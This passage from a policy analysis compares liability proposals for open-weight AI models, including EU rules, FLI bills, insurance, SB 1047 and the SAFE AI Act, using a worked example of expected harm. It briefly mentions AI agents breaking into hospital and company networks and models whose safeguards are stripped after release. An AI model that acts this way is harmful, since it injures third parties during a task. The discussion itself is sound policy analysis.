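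The EU rule is stricter because, under the directive, no contract can limit or exclude a company's liability to an injured person, and national law can't cap the amount. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract between an original developer and a company that builds on its model can affect which of them bears the risk. The directive expressly allows a small software company to agree with a manufacturer using its software that the manufacturer won't seek reimbursement from it. National law determines whether a large developer's standard disclaimer has the same effect.

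A specific warning is often more useful to a developer than a general disclaimer. If the model card states that altered copies may give dangerous medical advice and that health apps need their own filters, the developer has better evidence that it took care and that the start-up did not. However, under EU law a developer can't avoid liability for an otherwise defective product by adding a warning, and a warning doesn't protect people who had no chance to read it. The hospital patient in the criminal case never used the model or accepted any terms, so neither the licence nor the model card would limit that patient's claim.

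## Proposals to change liability, and their effect on openness

Under existing law, someone harmed by an altered open model has a fairly weak claim against its original developer. Some legislators and campaign groups want to strengthen that claim, while others want to protect developers so that they keep publishing model weights.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If it does, there is a 0.1% chance that someone will use the model to cause $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million (0.001 × $10 billion). The company would gain $4 million from the release, mostly from new customers for its hosted service. It has $500 million in assets and can't pay more than that. Even if a court were certain to hold it liable for all the harm, it would expect to pay at most $500,000 (0.001 × $500 million), so it publishes.

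Whether the company should publish the weights depends on how much the public gains. If the public gains $3 million, this low-benefit model produces $7 million of benefits and $10 million of expected harm, a net loss of $3 million that liability fails to prevent. If the public gains $20 million, publishing this high-benefit model produces a net gain of $14 million. But if the company had to bear the full $10 million of expected harm, it would keep the weights private, because it receives only $4 million of the benefits.

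A company releases model weights too readily when it can't pay for the harm they cause. A law that only ensures it can pay makes the opposite problem worse, because a company that must pay for all the harm but receives few of the benefits is too reluctant to release weights.

More liability can also lead a company to release a model more safely rather than withhold it. Suppose $1 million of extra data filtering and testing would cut the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.02%. That would prevent $8 million of expected harm but reduce the company's expected liability by only $400,000, so the company doesn't spend the money. If it were liable for the full harm, it would spend the $1 million, face $2 million of remaining expected liability and still come out $1 million ahead by releasing the model. This is the best argument for stronger liability, but it depends on having a precaution that works.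 Filtering may work for some biological knowledge, but nobody has found an equivalent for hacking, where the company's only effective precaution may be to withhold the weights.

### Strict liability

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has argued since 2023 for strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) gives several reasons. Victims can't see how a company trained or tested its model, so they struggle to prove fault. Judges have no accepted standard for how much care a general-purpose model requires. Under negligence rules, a company that takes enough care can also ignore any harm its models still cause. For example, a company that tested ten models properly could publish all ten and owe nothing for the harm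 they caused, even if each still had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster.

Negligence can treat the two models in the example differently, which is an important advantage. A court using the formula in the previous section would compare the expected harm with the cost of withholding the model. Withholding the low-benefit model costs $7 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, so publishing it is careless. Withholding the high-benefit model costs $24 million, so publishing it is reasonable and the company owes nothing. Under strict liability, the company would owe the same for both. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main rule for releasing these models, partly because of this flexibility.

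But the court needs to know whether the public gains $3 million or $20 million, and nobody can measure the benefits of an open model that precisely. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need this estimate. The government could then correct for the lost benefits with a grant equal to the public's gain, which would make the high-benefit release profitable and leave the low-benefit one unprofitable. The grant would still require an estimate, but a funding agency would make it instead of a jury looking back after a disaster.

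Strict liability also favours closed models. Suppose the company could sell access to the high-benefit model and keep $12 million of its $24 million in benefits. It could then bear $10 million of expected liability and still profit, but it would lose money by giving the weights away. Part of that difference is justified, since the operator of a closed service can monitor it and reduce the risk. The rest exists only because an open developer lets other people have most of the benefits.

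If a release leads to $10 million of expected harm, but attackers would have caused 80% of it anyway with a rival's public model, the release adds only $2 million. Courts rarely accept the argument that the harm would have happened anyway, so the company could still owe damages for the full $10 million. A developer can therefore be liable for all the harm done with its model, whereas a marginal-risk standard counts only the harm the release adds.

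### The Future of Life Institute's bills

Fernandez wanted the EU's liability rules to cover non-commercial open-source models as well as commercial ones. The paper argues that companies could otherwise use the label "open source" to escape liability, that a model's licence does not affect what a criminal can do with it, and that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. Fernandez would consider a limited exemption for academic researchers, but only if they accepted security controls and outside audits and did not share the model, which would rule out posting the weights publicly.

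The paper responded to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission later withdrew. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes renewed calls for a European law after the recent incidents with AI agents, and interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a narrower proposal for American states. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers strictly liable if a model killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, destroyed more than $1 billion of property or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The act would apply only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, compared with the 10²³ that Fernandez proposed for Europe. It would also exempt accredited universities, without the conditions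 Fernandez had suggested.

Under the bill, a developer that publishes weights would be liable for any "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophe that someone causes with them, or with a model derived from them, within five years. That would probably include most catastrophes that follow the removal of safeguards. The bill's general rule on catastrophic harm has no time limit, and the text doesn't make clear which rule would prevail, so the developer and its insurer couldn't be sure that liability would end after five years. The open-weight clause applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines.

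The bill would exempt hosts, deployers and end users that are independent of the developer. It would also exempt anyone who modifies a model, even by removing its safeguards, unless they are a frontier developer, though other laws would still apply. Victims of catastrophes could sue the few companies most likely to have money, but the app user who took too many painkillers would have no claim under the bill.

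The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) says the bill will give developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". That is plausible for Google or Meta, which could pay $10 billion, but not for the company in the example, whose expected liability stays at $500,000 because the bill requires neither insurance nor minimum assets. The bill does prevent one way of hiding money, by making a parent company liable too if it manages a subsidiary's AI development day to day. Passive investors are not liable. Rich companies would have a good reason to stop publishing their most capable weights, while companies with few assets would have much less reason to, so open release could shift towards the developers least able to compensate anyone.

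The Future of Life Institute (2026) also offers states a bill based on product liability, which would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. According to a summary from the Future of Life Institute (2026), the alteration must also be unforeseeable. This requirement matters a great deal for open weights, because without it every developer could blame whoever modified the model. Deployers and distributors could share liability under this bill, each according to its contribution to the harm, so the start-up that sold the health app could not escape liability by blaming the developer.

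### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, who also favours strict liability, has proposed two ways to deal with disasters too large for a company to pay for. One is to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

Suppose the weakness that could cause the $10 billion disaster also has a 5% chance of causing a $5 million accident. The company's assets are too small to cover $9.5 million of the disaster's expected harm. A court could offset this by adding $190 million in punitive damages after the small accident, since a 5% chance of paying $190 million has an expected cost of $9.5 million. The company would then have a reason to prevent the disaster even though it could not pay for the damage.

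The court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which would be difficult. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages more than nine times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional, and here they would be 38 times the loss. The small accident might never reach court if investigators couldn't tell which open model the attacker had used.

Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous abilities. In the example, an insurer that covered the whole $10 billion would charge at least $10 million, so the company would not publish. A smaller policy might not change that company's decision to release. With $1 billion of cover, the premium would be about $1 million and the company would still expect $500,000 of uninsured liability, for a total of about $1.5 million, well below its $4 million gain. The policy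 would have to exceed $3.5 billion to stop the release. At that level, victims of the disaster could recover about 40% of their losses, compared with 5% from the uninsured company.

Insurance can also reward precautions. If filtering and testing cut the risk to 0.02%, the premium for full cover could fall from $10 million to $2 million, saving far more than the $1 million the extra work costs. But the insurer would have to be able to tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.02% risk. Car insurers can compare millions of drivers, whereas nobody has seen a catastrophe from an open model, and even a thousand releases with a 0.1% risk would produce only one on average. The insurer would have to rely on the developer's tests, which are uncertain.

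Another reason open weights are harder to insure than a hosted service is that the developer can't change the copies people already have. The insurer of a hosted service can raise the premium or demand new filters each year. If the insurer of an open model learns after release about a better way of attacking hospitals, it can't have those copies changed. It would have to price several years of risk on the day of release, and would probably charge extra for its uncertainty. Insurers might also refuse to cover the most capable open models. Compulsory insurance would then effectively ban their release, even if no official had decided that they should stay private.

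The United States handles a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to buy private insurance and share larger losses through an industry pool, and by capping their liability. A pool of AI developers could pay for a larger disaster than any one company could, but it would weaken each member's incentive to take care. Developers abroad, such as Moonshot in China, could also publish models without joining, unless hosts required proof of insurance before distributing models above a certain level of ability.

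A university that earns nothing from a model can't afford even a small insurance premium, so any requirement to insure should apply only to models above a capability threshold. Testers should measure a model's capabilities after retraining it, because a developer could otherwise reduce its premium by adding refusals that anyone can remove.

### Shields for open developers

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability. The Fulcrum, a news site, describes the position that AI developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. In the example, this would reduce the company's expected liability from $500,000 to nothing. The company releases the model with or without this protection, so the only effect is to remove what little reason it had to take precautions.

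A liability shield makes more sense for a developer with nothing to gain from publishing. If a university earns nothing from a small model for teaching chemistry, fear of a $50,000 legal bill may be enough to keep the model private, even if the chance of serious harm is tiny. Gomes describes a 2025 paper by Wong for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that proposes broad protection for open developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools. Developers of riskier models would not get the same protection.

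The law should classify a model's risk by what the model can do after retraining, and any liability shield should depend on that classification. The label "educational tool" describes what a developer intends, but someone can retrain an open chemistry tutor for another purpose. Hugging Face removed one altered GLM-5.3 but not another, which suggests how easily a label can decide the outcome. The disaster in the example should put both models in a high-risk tier, where the developer would keep whatever liability ordinary law imposes.

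The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a different kind of protection in October 2026. Leading AI companies want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. The institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting the exemption but requiring companies that use it to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are occasional and hard to plan around.

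The exemption would make open release more profitable, but it would not protect a company from injury claims. Under full liability, the company in the example would lose $6 million by publishing, so it would publish only if the exemption were worth more than that. A large enough reward would get the high-benefit model published, but also the low-benefit one.

The outcome then depends on the independent evaluation. An evaluation that measures only danger would pass both of these models or neither, because they are equally dangerous. The evaluators would have to consider the public benefit too, or set a pass mark so strict that any model that met it would be worth releasing even if its benefits were modest. A fixed schedule would also put them under pressure, much as Thinking Machines' announced date did for Inkling 2 Small. The trade looks best for older closed models that are no more capable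 than ones people can already download.

### Liability for deployers and hosts

Gomes would place more responsibility on businesses that make money from open models, including cloud providers, hosts and companies that sell fine-tuning. They would be liable for foreseeable harm if they distributed a model without adequate safeguards. This suits the health app well because the start-up, unlike the original developer, can add filters to the app, test it and charge customers enough to cover its insurance.

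Deployer liability does nothing about a criminal who runs a private copy, since there is no deployer to sue. Gomes acknowledges that liability mainly affects commercial actors and does not address non-commercial misuse. If the example's $10 million of expected harm comes from such misuse, both models are published and the risk stays the same.

Hosts need more protection than deployers because they earn little from each file. If a host makes $100 from a model and sees a one in a million chance of a $1 billion claim, its expected loss is $1,000, so it would do better to delete the model. With more than 2.6 million public models to review, it would probably delete many harmless ones too. A narrower rule would make a host liable only if it ignored a specific, credible warning. That would encourage it to act on reports of altered hacking models without guessing which other files might lead to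 a lawsuit.

The table shows what the company in the example would do under each rule. "Full cover" means enough insurance to pay for the entire disaster.

| Rule | Low-benefit model, better kept private | High-benefit model, better published |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability without insurance | Published | Published |
| Strict liability with full cover | Withheld | Withheld |
| Strict liability with full cover and a grant equal to the public's gain | Withheld | Published |
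| Negligence with full cover and a court that knows all the figures | Withheld | Published |
| Shield against claims for third-party misuse | Published | Published |
| Full liability, plus an antitrust exemption worth $7 million but no evaluation | Published | Published |
| Liability only for deployers and hosts, when a criminal uses a private copy | Published | Published |

Only two of these rules give the right answer for both models, and both need a good estimate of the public benefit.

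### SB 1047 and modified models

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care that their largest models did not create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

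The bill's rule on modified models mattered most for open weights. A developer's duty covered fine-tuned copies of its model unless someone had used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning, in which case the modifier became the responsible developer. The bill also required the developer's safety protocol to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications.

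This is close to the EU's rule that a modifier becomes a developer after using a third of the original computing power. Both rules leave the original developer responsible for tampering that takes little computing power, which is reasonable because the developer can test for it before release and an anonymous modifier won't. But SB 1047 would have gone further than the EU by forbidding a developer to publish a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If tests showed that a copy with its safeguards removed could cause mass casualties, the developer could not have defended the release by saying that the original model refused to help.

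The bill's final text required a shutdown mechanism only for models and copies the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to copies downloaded to other people's computers. Critics had feared that developers would have to be able to switch those off too. The worry about legal uncertainty was better founded, since nobody could be sure what counted as reasonable care for an open model. The bill let the state's attorney general sue but gave injured people no new right to do so.

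In his veto message, Newsom objected to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost, because a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California passed the following year, kept the idea of published safety frameworks but dropped the duty of reasonable care.

### The AI LEAD Act and the duty-of-care drafts

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the act would let people sue a developer over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product or a system that was unreasonably dangerous when deployed.

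A claimant could usually prove a defective design by showing that a reasonable alternative existed. That is hard with open weights because no known safeguard withstands a determined attacker. But the bill also allows a claim that a design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term that Leake & Andersson note it doesn't define. A claimant could use this provision to argue that a model was too dangerous to publish in any form. A developer could reply that publishing is a way of distributing a model, not part of its design. The bill would also make a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, so the health app's maker could not avoid liability by blaming the company that supplied the model.

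Two Senate drafts frame liability as a duty of care. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act, which is nearly 300 pages long. According to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, it would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Read literally, that standard would be very hard to meet for developers who release open weights, because they can foresee many kinds of misuse but can prevent few of them after release. Courts would probably require only reasonable steps, so they would still have to decide whether publishing the weights was reasonable.

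The other draft comes from negotiations between the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and two senior members of the Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

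The draft would cover only models with the most advanced capabilities. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models, and their leading models are all closed. If the senators covered only that group, an open-weight model like Amazon's Ergo might fall outside the duty. A threshold based on how dangerous a model is, regardless of how it compares with other models, would avoid this.

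### Bills about AI agents

The break-ins by AI agents led to another group of proposals in autumn 2026. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal penalties can deter where damages don't, because an executive may fear a conviction even if the company has no money left. But a developer that publishes weights doesn't know who is building agents from them. A criminal rule would strongly discourage developers from ever publishing a model that can write code, unless prosecutors had to prove that the developer knew about the attack or ignored an obvious danger.

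On 7 October, Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' agents. The hospital patient from the previous section is such a third party. For open weights, the most important question is whose agent it is. If Moonshot publishes a model, a stranger adds tools to it and the resulting agent breaks into a hospital, a court could treat the agent as the stranger's, Moonshot's or both. A law meant to cover open models should settle this in its definitions.

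### The SAFE AI Act

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The others are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, which no longer overrides stronger state laws.

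Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The other two bills rely on independent organisations for testing. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

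Critics say the SAFE AI Act would require developers to get permission to publish weights. Hashim and colleagues' account only partly supports this. They describe MONITOR as the licensing bill, because it requires developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act instead allows the government to object. The difference may be small in practice, since a developer would still have to wait for the tests and meet the standards. For open weights, the rule is meant to make developers wait, because a test is of little use after publication.

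Critics also say the bill would cover later fine-tuned versions of a model. Hashim and colleagues do not mention such a rule, and its effect would depend on how the bill defined a new model. If every fine-tuned copy of a frontier model needed its own government test, the hospital's supplier could not comply and open modification would largely stop. If a copy counted as new only after a large amount of extra training, as in SB 1047, people making smaller changes could continue freely. The government could then account for foreseeable tampering by testing the original model with its safeguards removed.

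The sponsors have not specifically answered either criticism. Their published case dates from 19 November, when they had released only an outline, and it doesn't mention open weights. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the power to stop models as targeted at serious and immediate dangers, and promises due process. Maloy argues that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use. That is a good answer to the claim that developers should never have to wait, but it doesn't settle the position of people who modify models.

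The liability clause may affect open-weight models less than the testing rules do. If an agent that a hospital runs for paperwork breaks into another company's network, the action is clearly unintended. But if a criminal tells a downloaded model to break in, the model is doing what its user intended, and the developer could argue that the clause doesn't apply. Most of the misuse people worry about with open weights is of this second kind.

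Another weakness is that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once. If open models stay only a few months behind closed ones in hacking, people will be able to download models that hack as well as today's best closed ones long before the tests become compulsory.

### Using tests to define reasonable care

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights wants to know in advance what a court will expect. Testing and security standards could provide that guidance if courts treated compliance as evidence of reasonable care, or if a law made compliance a safe harbour that blocks a liability claim altogether.

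SB 1047 took the milder approach. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated risks. Under the bill, these factors were relevant but not conclusive, so a long protocol would not have been enough to win a case, and a developer could not have been certain of its legal position when it released a model.

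Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes the stronger approach as a "carrot", in which companies receive immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. A company that doesn't fear a lawsuit may be more open about its test results. This is an advantage, because liability can also discourage testing. Fernandez, for example, would use the risks listed in a model card as evidence of what the developer knew. That is fair to victims, but a company's lawyers might respond by shortening the card. A duty to test deals with this better, because a company would gain nothing by staying ignorant. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress create such a duty for unexpected abilities, and that obligations depend partly on whether a harm can be contained and remedied. Under that principle, an open release would need more testing than a hosted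 service with the same abilities.

A safe harbour can reward companies for audits that do not make their models safer. Suppose an audit costs $300,000 and gives the company in the example complete immunity, so victims lose their claims against it. The company would pay for the audit even if it did nothing for safety, because immunity removes $500,000 of expected liability. With full compulsory cover, immunity would be worth about $10 million, and the company would have a strong reason to look for an undemanding auditor.

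A badly chosen standard could make this worse. A safe harbour based only on the score of the unaltered gpt-oss, which refused to answer questions about biological threats, would have protected a developer that never tested a retrained copy.

A useful safe harbour would require tests of a retrained version of the model, with the attacker's budget and the pass mark fixed in advance. The developer would lose protection if it hid a result or knew of a danger the tests missed. The standard would also need regular updates, because a new retraining method might become easy to download within a year.

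Meeting a standard should protect a developer from liability only for the harm that standard addresses. If thieves steal unreleased weights from a company that met RAND's SL3, its security could count as reasonable care in a case about the theft. If a criminal replaces a signed file on a hosting site, the signature could protect the developer in a case about the replacement. Neither precaution affects whether the genuine model helps people break into hospitals, so neither should protect the developer from a claim about that.

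### Evidence that liability changes releases

There is very little evidence about how liability affects decisions to publish weights. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek say their release decisions depend on a model's abilities and sometimes on society's readiness, and none of them mentions expected damages. This is only weak evidence that liability has no effect, because companies seldom publish their legal advice.

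Companies clearly care about liability in general. Fernandez compared the terms of service of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in 2023. All five offered their products "as is" and disclaimed most damages, and four capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the user had paid. They responded to legal risk by rewriting contracts, which costs much less than making a model safer. Partly for this reason, FLI's model bills would void contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability on to its business customers.

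Companies have also changed hosted products after being sued. In late 2025, while facing suits over the deaths of teenagers, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and the press were also pressuring the company, so the suits may not have been decisive. Character.AI could make the change only because it ran the service itself.

The closest example involving open weights is Meta's decision in 2024 to withhold the image-reading versions of Llama from users in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, and the dispute was mainly about privacy and training data. The decision shows that legal uncertainty can stop a large company from offering weights in a particular market, but not that liability for injuries would do the same.

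The history of childhood vaccines suggests what happens when manufacturers face high liability and most of the benefit goes to other people. After a wave of American lawsuits in the 1980s, several companies stopped making these vaccines. Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault compensation scheme, later funded by a tax on each dose, that pays many injured people without their having to sue the manufacturer. A similar fund could compensate people harmed by open models that have large benefits. But vaccines need official approval before they can be sold, and without a similar check, a fund for open models would compensate victims without discouraging dangerous releases.

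If a state adopted a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, researchers could compare developers just above and below the threshold, before and after the law took effect. They could check whether developers above it released the weights of fewer models, tested more thoroughly or trained slightly smaller models to avoid the law. But there are so few developers near the threshold that even a large effect might take years to detect.
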